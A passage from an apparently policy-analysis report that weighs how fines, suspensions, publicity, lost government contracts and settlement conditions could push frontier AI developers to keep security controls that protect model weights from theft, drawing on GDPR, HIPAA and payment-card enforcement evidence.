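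These two studies are the most relevant to model weights because they concern theft. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), which used a similar design, found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer trackers than they would have without the law. That result may not carry over to AI security. CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, warns against generalising from studies of online advertising, which depends unusually heavily on personal data.

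All three studies measure the effect of the whole law, which also created new duties and attracted wide publicity. Isolating the effect of a fine is much harder. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) looked at traffic to 1,104 websites around January 2019, when CNIL fined Google €50 million. The law reduced usage most at about that time, but the design could not show that the fine was the cause. Fewer visits also would not mean that companies were complying better.

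Park and Hastings's comparison of three sets of rules cannot show that fines work. They report that compliance is higher where enforcement is stronger, with "success rates" of 92 per cent for US health privacy law, 87 per cent for the GDPR and 32 per cent for the payment card industry's security standard. But they calculated the first two rates from the number of penalties, treating fewer penalties as greater success, so an authority that never fined anyone would score 100 per cent.

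A high legal maximum may also have little effect if companies expect to pay much less. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, cites fines ranging from €90 to €50 million. It also describes interviews with case officers at the UK regulator, whose limited resources led it to prefer cooperation to confrontation. In the United States, four health organisations recently paid a total of $1,165,000 after ransomware attacks, or $2.73 for each of the 427,000 people affected, according to Lopez's *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities*.

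### Could higher fines backfire?

Under the earlier formula, a company's decision to report a breach depends on the *ratio* between the penalty after disclosure and the penalty after detection. Doubling both penalties therefore doesn't change whether the company reports the breach or hides it, even though it has more to lose by admitting it.

The law can also penalize concealment more heavily than the lapse itself. Thomson Reuters reports that in one health privacy case, officials proposed fining a hospital system $1,000 a day for security violations and $50,000 a day for failing to notify people of a breach. The law's yearly cap cut the total to about $2.15 million, and a cap like this weakens the incentive to report.

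Smaller developers have a different complaint. MIT Sloan reports that the GDPR raised the cost of storing data by about 20 per cent on average, with the largest increase for the smallest firms studied. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites survey figures that put typical compliance costs between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and $70 million for large ones. But these are the costs of obeying the law, and a smaller fine does nothing for a small company that already obeys it. Help with compliance would do more, such as the free advice and training for small defence contractors that Mitch and colleagues describe. A thief can do as much harm with a small developer's model as with an equally capable one from a large developer, so a low fine for small companies could leave a serious risk in place.

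High fines may also lead companies to perfect their paperwork without fixing weak systems. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations can treat rigid rules as a "check-the-box" exercise. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates. An authority can reduce this problem by basing penalties on penetration tests as well as documents.

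If fines are too low, companies treat them as the price of breaking the rules. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study of online advertising, argues that a €1 million fine does not deter a firm with billions in profit. In principle, such a price would be acceptable if the fine covered the expected harm to outsiders, because a company would then break a rule only when it gained more than that. But nobody can reliably estimate that harm for a stolen frontier model. The study also discusses high penalties for those who break the law deliberately and guidance for those who don't understand it. A developer that knowingly leaves a security control off belongs in the first group.

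### Suspension, publicity and lost contracts

Stopping a developer's work can cost it far more than a fine. The regulator that Mitch and colleagues describe could halt the training or release of frontier models after repeated or severe violations, until the developer fixed the critical problems. If a month's halt cost OpenAI 5 per cent of a year's revenue, or $2.5 billion, a daily fine of $1 million would take almost seven years to reach that sum. A 10 per cent chance of such a halt would amount to an expected loss of $250 million, far more than the $20 million cost of the control.

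A suspension also gives the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly, because it lasts until the problem is fixed. It is therefore a poor response to Version A, where the company has already restored the limit, and in Version B it would not recover the stolen weights. Regulators may also hesitate to suspend a service that hospitals or government agencies use every day. A halt to training would spare those customers but still delay the developer relative to its rivals.

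Publicity is cheaper for the state. The health department lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a website known as the "wall of shame", and the NRC publishes its enforcement actions. Park and Hastings recommend public disclosure over higher fines for the card industry, partly because businesses might stop accepting cards if fines became too high. Frontier developers, by contrast, are unlikely to give up their main product because of high fines.

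Investors may react more strongly than customers. According to UEA, Motoki and Pinto's study of 62 breaches found that share prices fell by up to 5.3 per cent over five days, compared with firms outside the GDPR. A fall of 5.3 per cent would take about $48 billion off the value of a company worth $900 billion. But Motoki and Pinto think the falls may reflect the legal costs that investors expect, including those associated with fines, so publicity might hurt less if the fines were small. The breaches they studied were also not thefts of model weights. A falling share price is a more immediate threat to Anthropic, which went public in November, than to OpenAI, which is still private. An authority would have to wait until the developer had fixed a weakness before publishing the details, because they would otherwise help other thieves.

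The government can also stop buying from a developer. A cloud provider that falls short of federal security standards can lose its authorisation to work for agencies, and a contractor can lose its clearance to handle classified work. If federal contracts earned a developer $300 million a year in profit, a 10 per cent chance of losing them for a year would cost it $30 million on average, enough to justify the $20 million control. But a developer with few government customers could ignore the threat, and an agency that depends on the model might be reluctant to carry it out.

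Settlements can include conditions that a fine does not. In the $252 million export case over semiconductor equipment, the company had to dismiss the compliance staff responsible for the shipments, according to Alvarez & Marsal. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to dismiss managers who had tolerated bypasses, but a company negotiating a settlement has an interest in dismissing junior staff instead.
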